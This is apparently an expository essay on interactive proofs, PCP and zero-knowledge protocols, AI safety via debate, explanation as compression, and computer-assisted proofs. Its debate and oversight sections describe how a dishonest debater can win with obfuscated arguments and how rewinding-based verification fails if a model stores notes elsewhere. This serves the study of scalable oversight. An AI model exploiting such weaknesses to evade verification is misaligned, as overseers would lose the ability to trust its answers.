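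The task in such problems is to decide whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, that leads to a win. Shamir's proof turns "for every" into a product and "there is" into the polynomial for "or". Each step can double the degree, so the prover's messages would soon be too long to send. But x² = x when x is 0 or 1, so the proof can remove the higher powers after every step without changing the polynomial's values when its variables are all 0 or 1.

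Most experts believe that some PSPACE problems take exponential time to solve. If so, a verifier with little time can confirm answers that would take too long to work out. But a single prover can't convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything outside PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can explore every possible conversation, one branch at a time, and calculate the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier.

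### Checking a few bits of a written proof

Spot checks of an ordinary document can easily miss a single error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of an organizer checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If only one of 1,000 requirements fails, a random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and the organizer needs 693 checks to have an even chance of catching it.

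The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), from the early 1990s, shows that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the stated length, any text offered as one fails with at least a fixed probability. In later versions, the checker reads only three bits and catches a false claim almost half the time, so 40 repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a trillion.

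The rewritten proof consists mostly of polynomial values. As with the two lines in the sum-check example, different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so a single mistake spreads through the whole text. The reader checks the same number of bits for a 13-line proof as for the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the reader learns nothing about number theory from those bits, and whoever writes the new version must have the complete proof.

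### Zero-knowledge proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff invented interactive proofs because they wanted zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true. For example, a prover who knows a relabelling that turns graph G into graph H might want to prove that such a relabelling exists while keeping it secret.

1. The prover relabels G at random and sends the result, a new graph J.
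2. The verifier flips a coin and asks for the relabelling that turns J into G or the one that turns J into H.
3. The prover sends it.

If G and H are not isomorphic, J can match only one of them, so the verifier catches a cheating prover at least half the time. But the verifier learns nothing about the secret, because it could have faked a record of the same conversation by picking G or H first, relabeling it to make J, and then writing down the matching question and answer. The real conversation is convincing only because the prover had to send J before hearing the question.

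Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that, if one-way functions exist, every claim with a written proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof. Someone with a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis could convince everyone that the proof exists while revealing only an upper limit on its length.

A verifier can therefore become convinced with little work even when an explanation is long, secret or unknown. An explanation may still exist. In the graph example, the triangle explains the result, and a prover with a secret proof may understand it completely.

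### What conviction costs and leaves out

The verifier also learns nothing that helps with the next case. Someone convinced in this way that the millionth digit of π is 1 has to start again for the next digit.

The prover may have to do far more work than the original computation required. For a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, Shamir's prover needs at least 2^(S log S) steps, which can be exponential in T. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a "doubly efficient" protocol that reduces the prover's work to a polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's work still grows with the number of steps that must run in sequence.

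Another limit is that someone has to state the claim formally. In the sum-check example, the verifier had to calculate f at x = 5, even though 5 isn't a truth value. A polynomial has a value there, but a lawyer can't judge whether a contract is acceptable when one of its clauses is "5". Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical theorems don't carry over to computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement or the web. No efficient interactive proof can cover all of these computations, because when the result depends on every answer from the source, the verifier has to check every answer.

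Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. A false result then requires many false answers, so spot checks can find one of them.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced the work this takes when the prover is an AI model running on the verifier's computer. The verifier restores the model to a saved state before each question, so its answer can't depend on the other questions. This fails if the model can store notes elsewhere. Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that showed a weak image classifier up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit and took a majority vote of its answers. Typically, about 30 per cent of the answers would have to change to alter the result, and the verifier needed only 74 to 80 checks.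 The chance that 80 random checks all miss that many false answers is 0.7^80, less than one in two trillion. For the largest computations, the prover took about 59 times as long as the computation itself.

The method also avoids cryptography, which most practical systems of this kind rely on. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because AI has begun to undermine cryptographic assumptions. They cite the refutation of ETH and a result that, assuming that refutation, gives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Much of today's encryption relies on this problem being hard.

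In both papers, the verifier needs a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that people don't know how to carry out themselves.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using two AI systems as competing provers, which defend opposing answers before a human judge who picks the winner. They proved that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which the correct answer wins if both sides play perfectly.

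One of their examples is counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of 2^100 numbers, this takes 100 rounds. No step needs a polynomial, so the last step can also be a question that a person answers.

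Irving and colleagues write that the reason for the correct answer may be the whole tree of possible arguments, which is too large to show to a human. A debate follows one path through the tree, and if both debaters are strong, the result is evidence about the rest of the tree. In the prime example, the judge learns whether one number is prime, which doesn't explain the total.

The judge may not have to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique called cross-examination. Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation, Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that one. For a computation with a billion elementary logical steps, the judge reads about 33 bits.

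These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only" and say that debate depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they consider an empirical question.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a serious problem with this. Suppose N is the product of two enormous primes and Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that N is not prime, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong about at least one range. But he would have to factor N to find out which, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time. He has to guess, and he will probably lose. A judge therefore can't distinguish a sound long argument from one with a flaw that nobody can find.

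*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with limited computing time, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that an AI could judge is quite short.

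*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. He now estimates the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, Bob can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably find an estimate that is far off. The theorem shows that Bob can match Alice on average with not much more computing power than she has, as long as she splits each claim into only a few subclaims. The computing power he needs grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim.

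An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them show this is stable, because a few flawed studies wouldn't change the majority. A preprint of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

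A mathematical proof in which every step has to hold is not stable. For such a proof, the protocol has no advantage over simpler forms of debate, and the number of debates it takes to detect a lie can grow as fast as the length of the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

Their proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the whole field on similar grounds, since the existence of a winning strategy doesn't mean that training will find it. In the paper's model, the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts. For some problems, competing debaters never learn to give the right answers, while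 cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a person rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. Because people make errors, extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. If someone carries out each check correctly 99 per cent of the time, a true claim has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 independent checks. Lechner and colleagues found that wrong verdicts can do even more damage in training. For any whole number d above 1, debaters can learn some problems with d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of d × k mistakes.

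## Scientific explanation as compression

Someone who has conclusively verified a result may still want to know why it holds. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what a good explanation contains. One influential view is that explaining means deriving many facts from a few, which makes explanation a kind of compression. If this is right, an incompressible result has no explanation, and the theorems about incompressible strings also apply to explanation.

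### Many facts from few patterns

In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the law that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Sailors had known for much longer that most coasts have two high tides a day. These facts seemed unrelated until Isaac Newton derived both from the same laws.

By Newton's law of gravity, a body of mass M gives anything at distance r an acceleration of GM/r², where G is a constant. A planet that circles the Sun in time T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Setting the two equal gives Kepler's law:

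$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\, r^3$$

Tides arise because the Moon pulls the near side of the Earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side. Each difference is about 2GMR/d³, where M is now the Moon's mass, d its distance and R the Earth's radius. The oceans therefore bulge on both sides, and most coasts pass through both bulges in a day. The same formula explains why the Sun's tide is less than half the size of the Moon's, even though the Sun pulls the Earth almost 180 times as hard.

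Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that the essence of scientific explanation is making the world easier to understand by reducing the number of separate facts we have to take for granted. Newton's laws, for example, replace Kepler's laws, Galileo's law of falling bodies and the laws of gases. The laws that remain can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics. Friedman rejected the idea that explaining something means showing that it was to be expected, because a falling barometer gives us good grounds to expect a storm without explaining it.

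The difficulty is in counting the phenomena. We could join Kepler's laws and the facts about tides with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman replied that this still counts as several laws, because people can have separate grounds for accepting each part. Philip Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's definition and proposed to count patterns of derivation instead. An argument pattern, as defined by Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, is a derivation with blanks in it, together with instructions for filling the blanks and a record of which lines follow from which. Newton's pattern goes roughly like this:

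1. List the bodies, with their masses, positions and velocities.
2. Use the law of gravity to find the force on each one.
3. Divide each force by the body's mass to get its acceleration.
4. Calculate how the bodies move.

The pattern yields an orbit when the blanks are filled with the Sun and Mars, and the tides when they are filled with the Moon and the oceans. Kitcher counts a derivation as an explanation if it belongs to the set of derivations that gets the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning they strictly limit what can go in the blanks. Otherwise the pattern "A, therefore A" would explain everything. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing these three requirements, and accepts that they may fail to pick out a single best set.

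### Counting the bits

Statisticians have a version of this idea that does come with a formula. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model that lets us write down the data in the fewest digits. This is now the principle of minimum description length. We choose the hypothesis H that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help.

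Suppose a coin comes up heads 900 times in 1,000 flips. Writing down each result separately takes 1,000 bits. If we know the coin favours heads by nine to one, we can use a code that uses an average of 0.152 bits for each head and 3.32 for each tail. The whole record then takes 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32, or about 469 bits.

We also have to state the bias. The simple code in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) gives the exact share of heads, which has 1,001 possible values and so takes about 10 bits. Choosing from 32 evenly spaced values instead takes only 5 bits, and using the nearest one, 29/32, lengthens the encoded data by less than one bit. The total is then about 474 bits.

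The hypothesis specifies the bias, while the other 469 bits record which flips came up tails and stay unexplained. A hypothesis that listed the exact sequence would bring L(D | H) down to zero, but L(H) would rise to 1,000 bits. More data doesn't help, since for a million flips of the same coin, specifying the bias takes about 10 bits and recording the tails takes about 469,000.

### Pattern and noise in a single object

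Rissanen's method requires someone to decide which hypotheses to consider. In the 1970s Kolmogorov proposed a version that allows any pattern a program can describe. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, work out the theory. A model of a string x is a finite set S that contains x, and its complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set. The structure function is

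$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

Here α is the maximum number of bits allowed for describing the pattern, and h_x(α) is the number of bits then needed to pick x out of the smallest set containing x that can be described within that limit.

For the coin record, a tiny budget only allows the set of all strings of 1,000 flips, so h starts at 1,000. About 10 more bits are enough to specify "exactly 900 heads", which only about 2^464 strings satisfy, so h falls to 464. After that, each extra bit lowers h by only one, because only individual flips are left to describe. The bend in the curve separates the pattern from the noise. The curve for a million fair coin flips has no such bend. For the first million digits of π, the curve drops to zero as soon as the budget covers a program that computes them.

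This makes precise how a thing can be only partly explainable. For a table of planetary observations, for example, Vereshchagin and Vitányi count the laws of gravity as the meaningful information and the particular settings of the planets as accidental.

However, the split can also fall elsewhere. Suppose the shortest program for the table has k bits and finishes within 10^100 steps. The table then belongs to the set of everything that k-bit programs print within 10^100 steps. Describing this set takes very few bits, and picking out the table takes at most k more, so the two-part description is about as short as any description can be. But the "pattern" no longer includes gravity, which is now encoded in the k bits that count as noise.

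*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for every string that carries little information about which programs halt, and concludes that the theory "does not study strings in the physical world". To get the laws of gravity back into the pattern, we have to restrict the kinds of pattern we allow, as Rissanen did. Which part of an object counts as explainable therefore depends on how we choose that restriction, which the theory doesn't determine.

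### Derivations that run the wrong way

When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can calculate either length from the other, so we need to store only one. But the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall.

Kitcher replies that we have to compare whole systems of explanation. Science already derives the sizes of things such as flagpoles, stars and mountain ranges from how they originated and what has changed them since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose some, because unlit objects cast no shadow. A critic might appeal instead to the shadow an object would cast if someone lit it, but clear glass would have to be coated first, and an embryo's gut unrolled. Kitcher says such a list of unrelated conditions doesn't make a single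 pattern.

Newton's laws are a harder case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, which credits the objection to Barnes (1992). We can calculate where Mars is today from where it will be in a hundred years, using the same laws and kind of information as in a forecast. Both calculations unify equally well, yet we normally say that the present explains the future. Kitcher can't easily reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction, because he claims that our ordinary judgements about cause and effect come from unification.

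James Woodward starts from causes instead. On his account, an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. Cutting a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. Similarly, pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm.

Newton's law is also better than Kepler's on this account. By the formula above, a planet at the Earth's distance would have a year of about 258 days if the Sun were twice as massive. We can't work this out from Kepler's law, because it doesn't include the Sun's mass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that we can usually answer more questions of this kind with a law that holds under a wider range of changes. The law for a stretched spring fails when we pull too hard, while Newton's law of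 gravity fails only in conditions where general relativity matters. Laws that compress a lot of data therefore tend to be good causal laws too.

But the two accounts differ on the biased coin. Knowing that nine throws in ten land heads lets us cut the record to less than half its length, but we still don't know what makes the coin biased or how to change it. With a film of every throw, a physicist might work out each result from the coin's speed and spin. The film would be far longer than the 469 bits, so it wouldn't compress the record, but it would supply ordinary causes for incompressible results that the compression view leaves unexplained.

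### Compression that a mind can use

Kitcher's account counts the number of patterns but not the length of the derivations. We can derive every digit of π with a single pattern, in which we put a number n into a procedure for computing the nth digit. By this measure the millionth digit has an excellent explanation, even though working it out takes a computer.

Very compact systems can also be hard to read. All of propositional logic can be written with one connective, the Sheffer stroke, where p | q means "not both p and q". "If p then q" becomes p | (q | q), and "p or q" becomes (p | p) | (q | q). Paul Humphreys objected in 1993 that systems built on the stroke are more unified than the usual ones but much worse for understanding.

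Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, tries to keep the idea of compression while avoiding this problem. On this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation in their own mind. A fellow graduate student of Wilkenfeld's once memorized a whole proof about a Sheffer-stroke system for an exam. He would have been lost if he had forgotten one step, whereas an experienced logician remembers the main idea and a few methods and rebuilds the rest. Similarly, someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program doesn't understand much about what it predicts.

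Wilkenfeld accepts that causal knowledge usually helps us understand, because a fact about causes tends to apply to many cases. But people also understand mathematical truths, which have no causes. Knowing an event's effects can also help. If we know that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the First World War, we can guess that he was important and that his killers were foreigners.

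A six-year-old can know that her father is late because his meeting ran long, which looks like understanding without compression. Wilkenfeld replies that her mother, who has sat through such meetings, can infer more from the same fact and so understands it better. This is plausible, but it only compares people who already have some understanding, and doesn't show that the child's understanding comes from compression.

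If a mind must be able to use the representation, the length of the shortest program no longer determines whether a result has an explanation. A result may have a short program that nobody can use and a longer account that people can follow with the right training. Theorems about K therefore don't carry over directly to understanding in this sense, although human memory still limits how long the representation can be.

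### How much of the world is detail

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Irreducible Detail* that no general theory will ever predict most of what we want to know, and that our best theories already imply this. Thermodynamics implies that the exact state of a gas is very hard to learn. In finance, a cheap way to predict the price of a particular share would be so valuable that few people can have one for long. Hanson makes similar arguments about secret codes, inventions and the species in an ecosystem.

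Hanson extends the argument to intelligence, which he thinks comes mainly from having many tools that each work for a limited range of tasks. If so, there may be no simple theory of intelligence that would give the first AI project to find it an overwhelming lead. Today's large neural networks are mixed evidence for his view. A fairly short training program produces skills in many fields, which counts against it, but nobody knows how to summarize the trained network.

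Most of these examples concern the difficulty of prediction, which is different from incompressibility. Encrypted files, for instance, are hard to predict but can have short descriptions. A reader commenting on the essay also distinguishes fixed limits from systems that adapt to each new theory. Share prices are in the second group, since a pattern in them tends to disappear once traders act on it, though an economist may still be able to explain a crash after it has happened.

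A good explanation may also leave out detail. Michael Strevens holds that we should drop every fact that makes no difference to what we are explaining. To explain why a window broke, we need to mention the rock but not the path of each splinter. A container of gas may hold 6 × 10²³ molecules, and a full record of their paths would omit the important fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. Physicists can sometimes prove that details don't matter. For example, magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical temperatures, and physicists can use a technique called renormalization to show that this behaviour doesn't depend on what they are made of. We can predict the behaviour of the whole system without following its parts, as with the coarser descriptions of cellular automata.

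This reply works only when the question is about the whole. An investor who asks what one share will cost tomorrow, or a doctor who asks how one patient will respond to a drug, may need the details that a general theory leaves out.

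## Proofs that explain and proofs that only verify

Nothing causes 7 to be prime, so an account based on causes can't explain a theorem. Mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true usually look for a better proof. The formula for adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n shows how much two proofs of the same theorem can differ:

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

One proof uses induction:

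1. For n = 1, both sides equal 1.
2. Suppose the formula holds for some n. Adding n + 1 to both sides gives n(n+1)/2 + (n+1), which equals (n+1)(n+2)/2. This is the formula for n + 1, so the formula holds for every n.

The other proof is a picture of dots arranged in a staircase, with one dot in the top row, two in the next, and so on down to n in the bottom row. A second copy, turned upside down, fits against the first to make a rectangle with n rows of n + 1 dots, so the staircase has half of the rectangle's dots.

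Both proofs are complete. But the induction works only if someone already has the formula. A reader can also check every line of the induction without seeing where the division by two comes from, while the picture makes its source obvious.

Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) describes how Proclus, in the fifth century, applied the distinction to Euclid. To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, Euclid extends one side and uses the exterior angle this creates. Proclus objected that the exterior angle can't be the reason for the sum, because the angles have the same sum even when nobody extends the side.

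### What makes a proof explanatory

Mark Steiner gave the first modern analysis in 1978. On his account, an explanatory proof relies on a "characterizing property", which distinguishes an object from others in its family. Changing the property should turn the proof into a proof of a related theorem.

In the staircase, the relevant property is that each row is longer than the one before by the same amount. The odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on also grow steadily, and two copies of their staircase make n rows of 2n dots, so the first n odd numbers add up to n². The square numbers don't grow steadily, and two copies of their staircase don't make a rectangle. But a triangle with one 1, two 2s, three 3s and so on contains numbers that add up to 1² + 2² + … + n². Turn it to each of its three positions and lay the copies on top of each other. The three numbers at every point then add up to 2n + 1. The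 triangle has n(n+1)/2 points, so

$$1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2 = \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}$$

Induction also proves all these formulas, but someone has to supply the answer first each time. On Steiner's account, the picture is therefore more explanatory, and most readers would agree. But Hafner and Mancosu found a proof in real analysis that doesn't fit his account, even though mathematicians regard it as explanatory. Resnik and Kushner argued that whether a proof explains depends on what the reader wants to know. According to *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, Steiner's theory is no longer popular, although philosophers still tend to assume, as Steiner did, that explaining a theorem means giving a particular kind of proof.

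Marc Lange argues that whether a proof explains a result depends on what is striking about the result. If the result has a striking symmetry, for example, an explanatory proof derives it from a similar symmetry in the problem. The non-real solutions of a polynomial equation with real coefficients always come in pairs such as 2 + 3i and 2 − 3i. We can prove this by manipulating the algebra, but Lange explains it by the fact that the rules of arithmetic treat i and −i exactly alike, so swapping them turns one non-real solution into another. Critics reply that it is unclear why this feature counts as a symmetry.

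The sum formula has a striking feature: it covers even and odd n alike. The schoolboy method of pairing the first number with the last works for 1 to 1,000, but for 1 to 999 it leaves 500 without a partner and needs a separate argument. The picture of two staircases handles both cases in the same way, so Lange's account also favours it, at least for a reader who notices this feature of the formula. In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, Lange adds that whatever makes a proof explanatory also tends to make it beautiful, but that a proof can be beautiful without explaining.

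Kitcher's theory, which counts patterns of derivation, favors induction over the picture. Induction is a single pattern that proves thousands of formulas, while the picture must be redesigned for each one. Frans argues that proofs of the sum formula can still help to unify a reader's knowledge. But Hafner and Mancosu compared three ways of proving theorems about number systems that behave algebraically like the real numbers, and found that Kitcher's theory conflicts with mathematicians' judgments about which ones explain. One of the three, a mechanical procedure devised by Alfred Tarski, settles every elementary statement about these systems. It is as unified as a method can be, but following it rarely shows why a statement is true.

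Inglis and Mejía-Ramos define an explanation as whatever produces understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they expect an explanatory proof to draw attention to its key idea, help the reader organize the material and avoid overloading working memory. The staircase easily meets these conditions. On this account, a million-line proof could explain a theorem to a reader with a much larger memory but not to us.

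Philosophers even disagree about whether proofs by induction explain. Lange argues that they don't, because we could equally start at n = 5, where the sum is 15, and work both upwards and downwards. If both this proof and the ordinary one were explanatory, the cases n = 1 and n = 5 would each help explain the other, which would be circular, and Lange sees no ground for preferring either proof. Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, replies that the two proofs are not equally explanatory. Others reject Lange's assumption that a general statement explains its instances.

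### Coincidences

The twelfth decimal digit of both π and e (2.718281828459…, the base of natural logarithms) is 9. Calculating the two digits proves that they match but gives no reason for the match.

In *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* (2010), Lange argues that the parts of a mathematical coincidence have no common explanation. Two calculations may both use the rules of decimal arithmetic, for example, but that doesn't give their results a single explanation. A surprising fact isn't necessarily a coincidence, since many surprising facts have good explanations. A coincidence can have an easy proof, unlike Chaitin's unprovable bits of Ω.

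A theorem connecting the decimal digits of π and e might someday explain why they match in the twelfth place, but it would also have to allow for their disagreement in all eleven places before that. Two unrelated numbers should agree in about one place in ten anyway, so there is little reason to expect such a theorem.

Another apparent coincidence did turn out to have a reason. Pick any row, column or diagonal of the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator, and type its three digits forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 753357. All 16 numbers made this way are divisible by 37. The *Mathematical Gazette* asked in 1986 whether this was a coincidence, and Eric Nummela answered the following year. The digits along each line change by equal steps, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

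$$111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d)$$

and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. Dividing the 16 numbers one at a time would have proved the same fact without revealing this.

Martin (2021) argues in *Indeterminacy, Coincidence, and "Sourcing Newness" in Mathematical Research* that coincidences help mathematicians decide what to investigate. In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient of an important function in number theory, is one more than 196,883, the smallest number of dimensions in which a huge group of symmetries called the Monster can act nontrivially. Richard Borcherds proved in 1992 that this apparent coincidence reflects a deep connection between the function and the Monster.

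Showing that a fact *is* a coincidence is much harder, because it requires ruling out every possible common explanation. *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation* (Baker 2009) opens with Michael Potter's remark that the idea that mathematical truths can be accidental is repugnant to anyone who believes in a fundamentally ordered universe. Potter adds that this is not a sufficient reason to reject the idea.

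### Four theorems that computers proved

In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. A proof can start by supposing that some maps need five and taking the smallest of them. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, we can remove that country, colour the rest with four colours and put it back in a colour none of its neighbours has.

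A country with four neighbours requires one more step. Suppose the neighbours are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around it. Consider the connected block of red and blue countries that contains the red neighbour. If the block doesn't contain the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it frees red. If it does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so we can free green by swapping green and yellow throughout the green neighbour's connected block of green and yellow countries.

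Alfred Kempe claimed in 1879 to have extended this argument to five neighbours, which would have finished the proof. Percy Heawood found a mistake in Kempe's argument 11 years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken avoided the problem in 1976 by considering groups of countries. They showed that every map contains at least one arrangement from a long list, and used a computer to check that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample.

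Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what "proof" means. No mathematician could survey the whole argument, so people had to accept part of it based on a computer run, which Tymoczko considered a kind of experiment. He compared this to an imagined community accepting theorems because a brilliant mathematician called Simon says they are true.

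Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), reply that Appel and Haken's program followed the same known rules a mathematician would use to check the cases by hand. Neural networks are opaque in a way this program wasn't. But Duede and Davey argue that attaching a proof checker whose rules people understand solves the problem, even if nobody can survey the resulting proof.

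Later proofs of the four-colour theorem have used both fewer and more arrangements than Appel and Haken's. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as 1,482 for Appel and Haken's proof and 633 for a 1997 proof. Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in Coq in 2005. The 2026 proof uses more than 8,200 arrangements, and its programs take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores.

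The proof of the four-colour theorem by Inoue and colleagues is longer than earlier proofs because it proves more. Earlier proofs guaranteed one place where a map can be simplified, while this one finds many, spread over almost the whole map, so large maps can be coloured much faster. Inoue and colleagues wrote the proof to explain why these places exist, and they intend people to read everything except the computer runs. A proof with fewer cases is not always a better explanation. But every correct proof so far uses a computer, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes a continuing wish for a one-page proof or a deeper reason why the theorem is true.

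The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74 per cent of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. After years of work, a team of 12 referees could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales therefore organized a formal proof, finished in 2014, which removed the doubt about correctness but was not an attempt to find a simpler reason for the theorem.

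The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to colour whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Listing the colours is enough to prove that it is possible up to 7,824, but the proof that it is impossible up to 7,825 took about 200 terabytes. Other researchers later confirmed that proof with a formally verified checker. A general argument might one day show why the colouring has to fail eventually, but there could still be no explanation for the exact value 7,825 beyond the individual cases.

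The Erdős discrepancy problem concerns endless sequences of +1s and −1s. Choose a step size d and add up terms d, 2d, 3d and so on. Paul Erdős conjectured that, for every sequence and every bound, some choice of d eventually gives a total beyond the bound in one direction or the other. For a bound of 1, a short argument shows that no sequence can get past 11 terms:

1. A total of two terms is even, so it must be 0 to stay within the bound. The same is true after four terms, six terms and so on. So for every step size d, terms d and 2d are opposite, and so are terms 3d and 4d.
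2. Suppose term 1 is +1. Then term 2 is −1, term 4 is +1, term 3 is −1 and term 6 is +1.
3. Term 6 makes term 12 equal to −1. It also makes term 5 equal to −1, so term 10 is +1 and term 9 is −1.
4. But terms 9 and 12 must be opposite, by step 1 with d = 3. This is a contradiction.

In 2014, Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa proved by computer that the limit for a bound of 2 is 1,160 terms. Their proof filled 13 gigabytes. The following year, Terence Tao proved the conjecture for every bound in an ordinary paper. He used recent advances in number theory and ideas from an online collaboration rather than simplifying the computer's proof. His theorem doesn't yield the number 1,160, so it doesn't completely replace the earlier proof.

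No AI system seems to have published a shorter proof of any of these four theorems by early December 2026, but AI has found short proofs of other results. In July 2026 an OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Howlett (2026) quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who was surprised that the proof is short. A reader quoted in Physics World called an AI proof of another Erdős problem a "Book Proof", after the imaginary book in which Erdős said God keeps the best proof of every theorem.

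Insight succeeded soon after brute force on the discrepancy problem, but fifty years have not been enough for the four-colour theorem. Four cases are too few to estimate how often either happens. These proofs are also famous partly because they were so long, so a computer proof replaced a week later by a half-page argument would probably not be among them. Nobody has shown that any of the four theorems lacks a short proof.

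### What a proof is for

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to millions of lines of Lean, raised Tymoczko's question again in November 2026. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that people must be able to understand and share a proof. A proof gives readers their own reason to believe a theorem, and in principle they can check it without trusting anyone. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can discuss the ideas and find the errors together.

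Philosophers call the opposing position the Standard View. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote Jeremy Avigad's version, in which an ordinary mathematical claim is a theorem exactly when its translation into a formal system can be proved in that system. On this view, a correct Lean proof is enough to establish a theorem, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), thinks that people who value mathematical truth independently of human understanding should welcome the truths that AI confirms.

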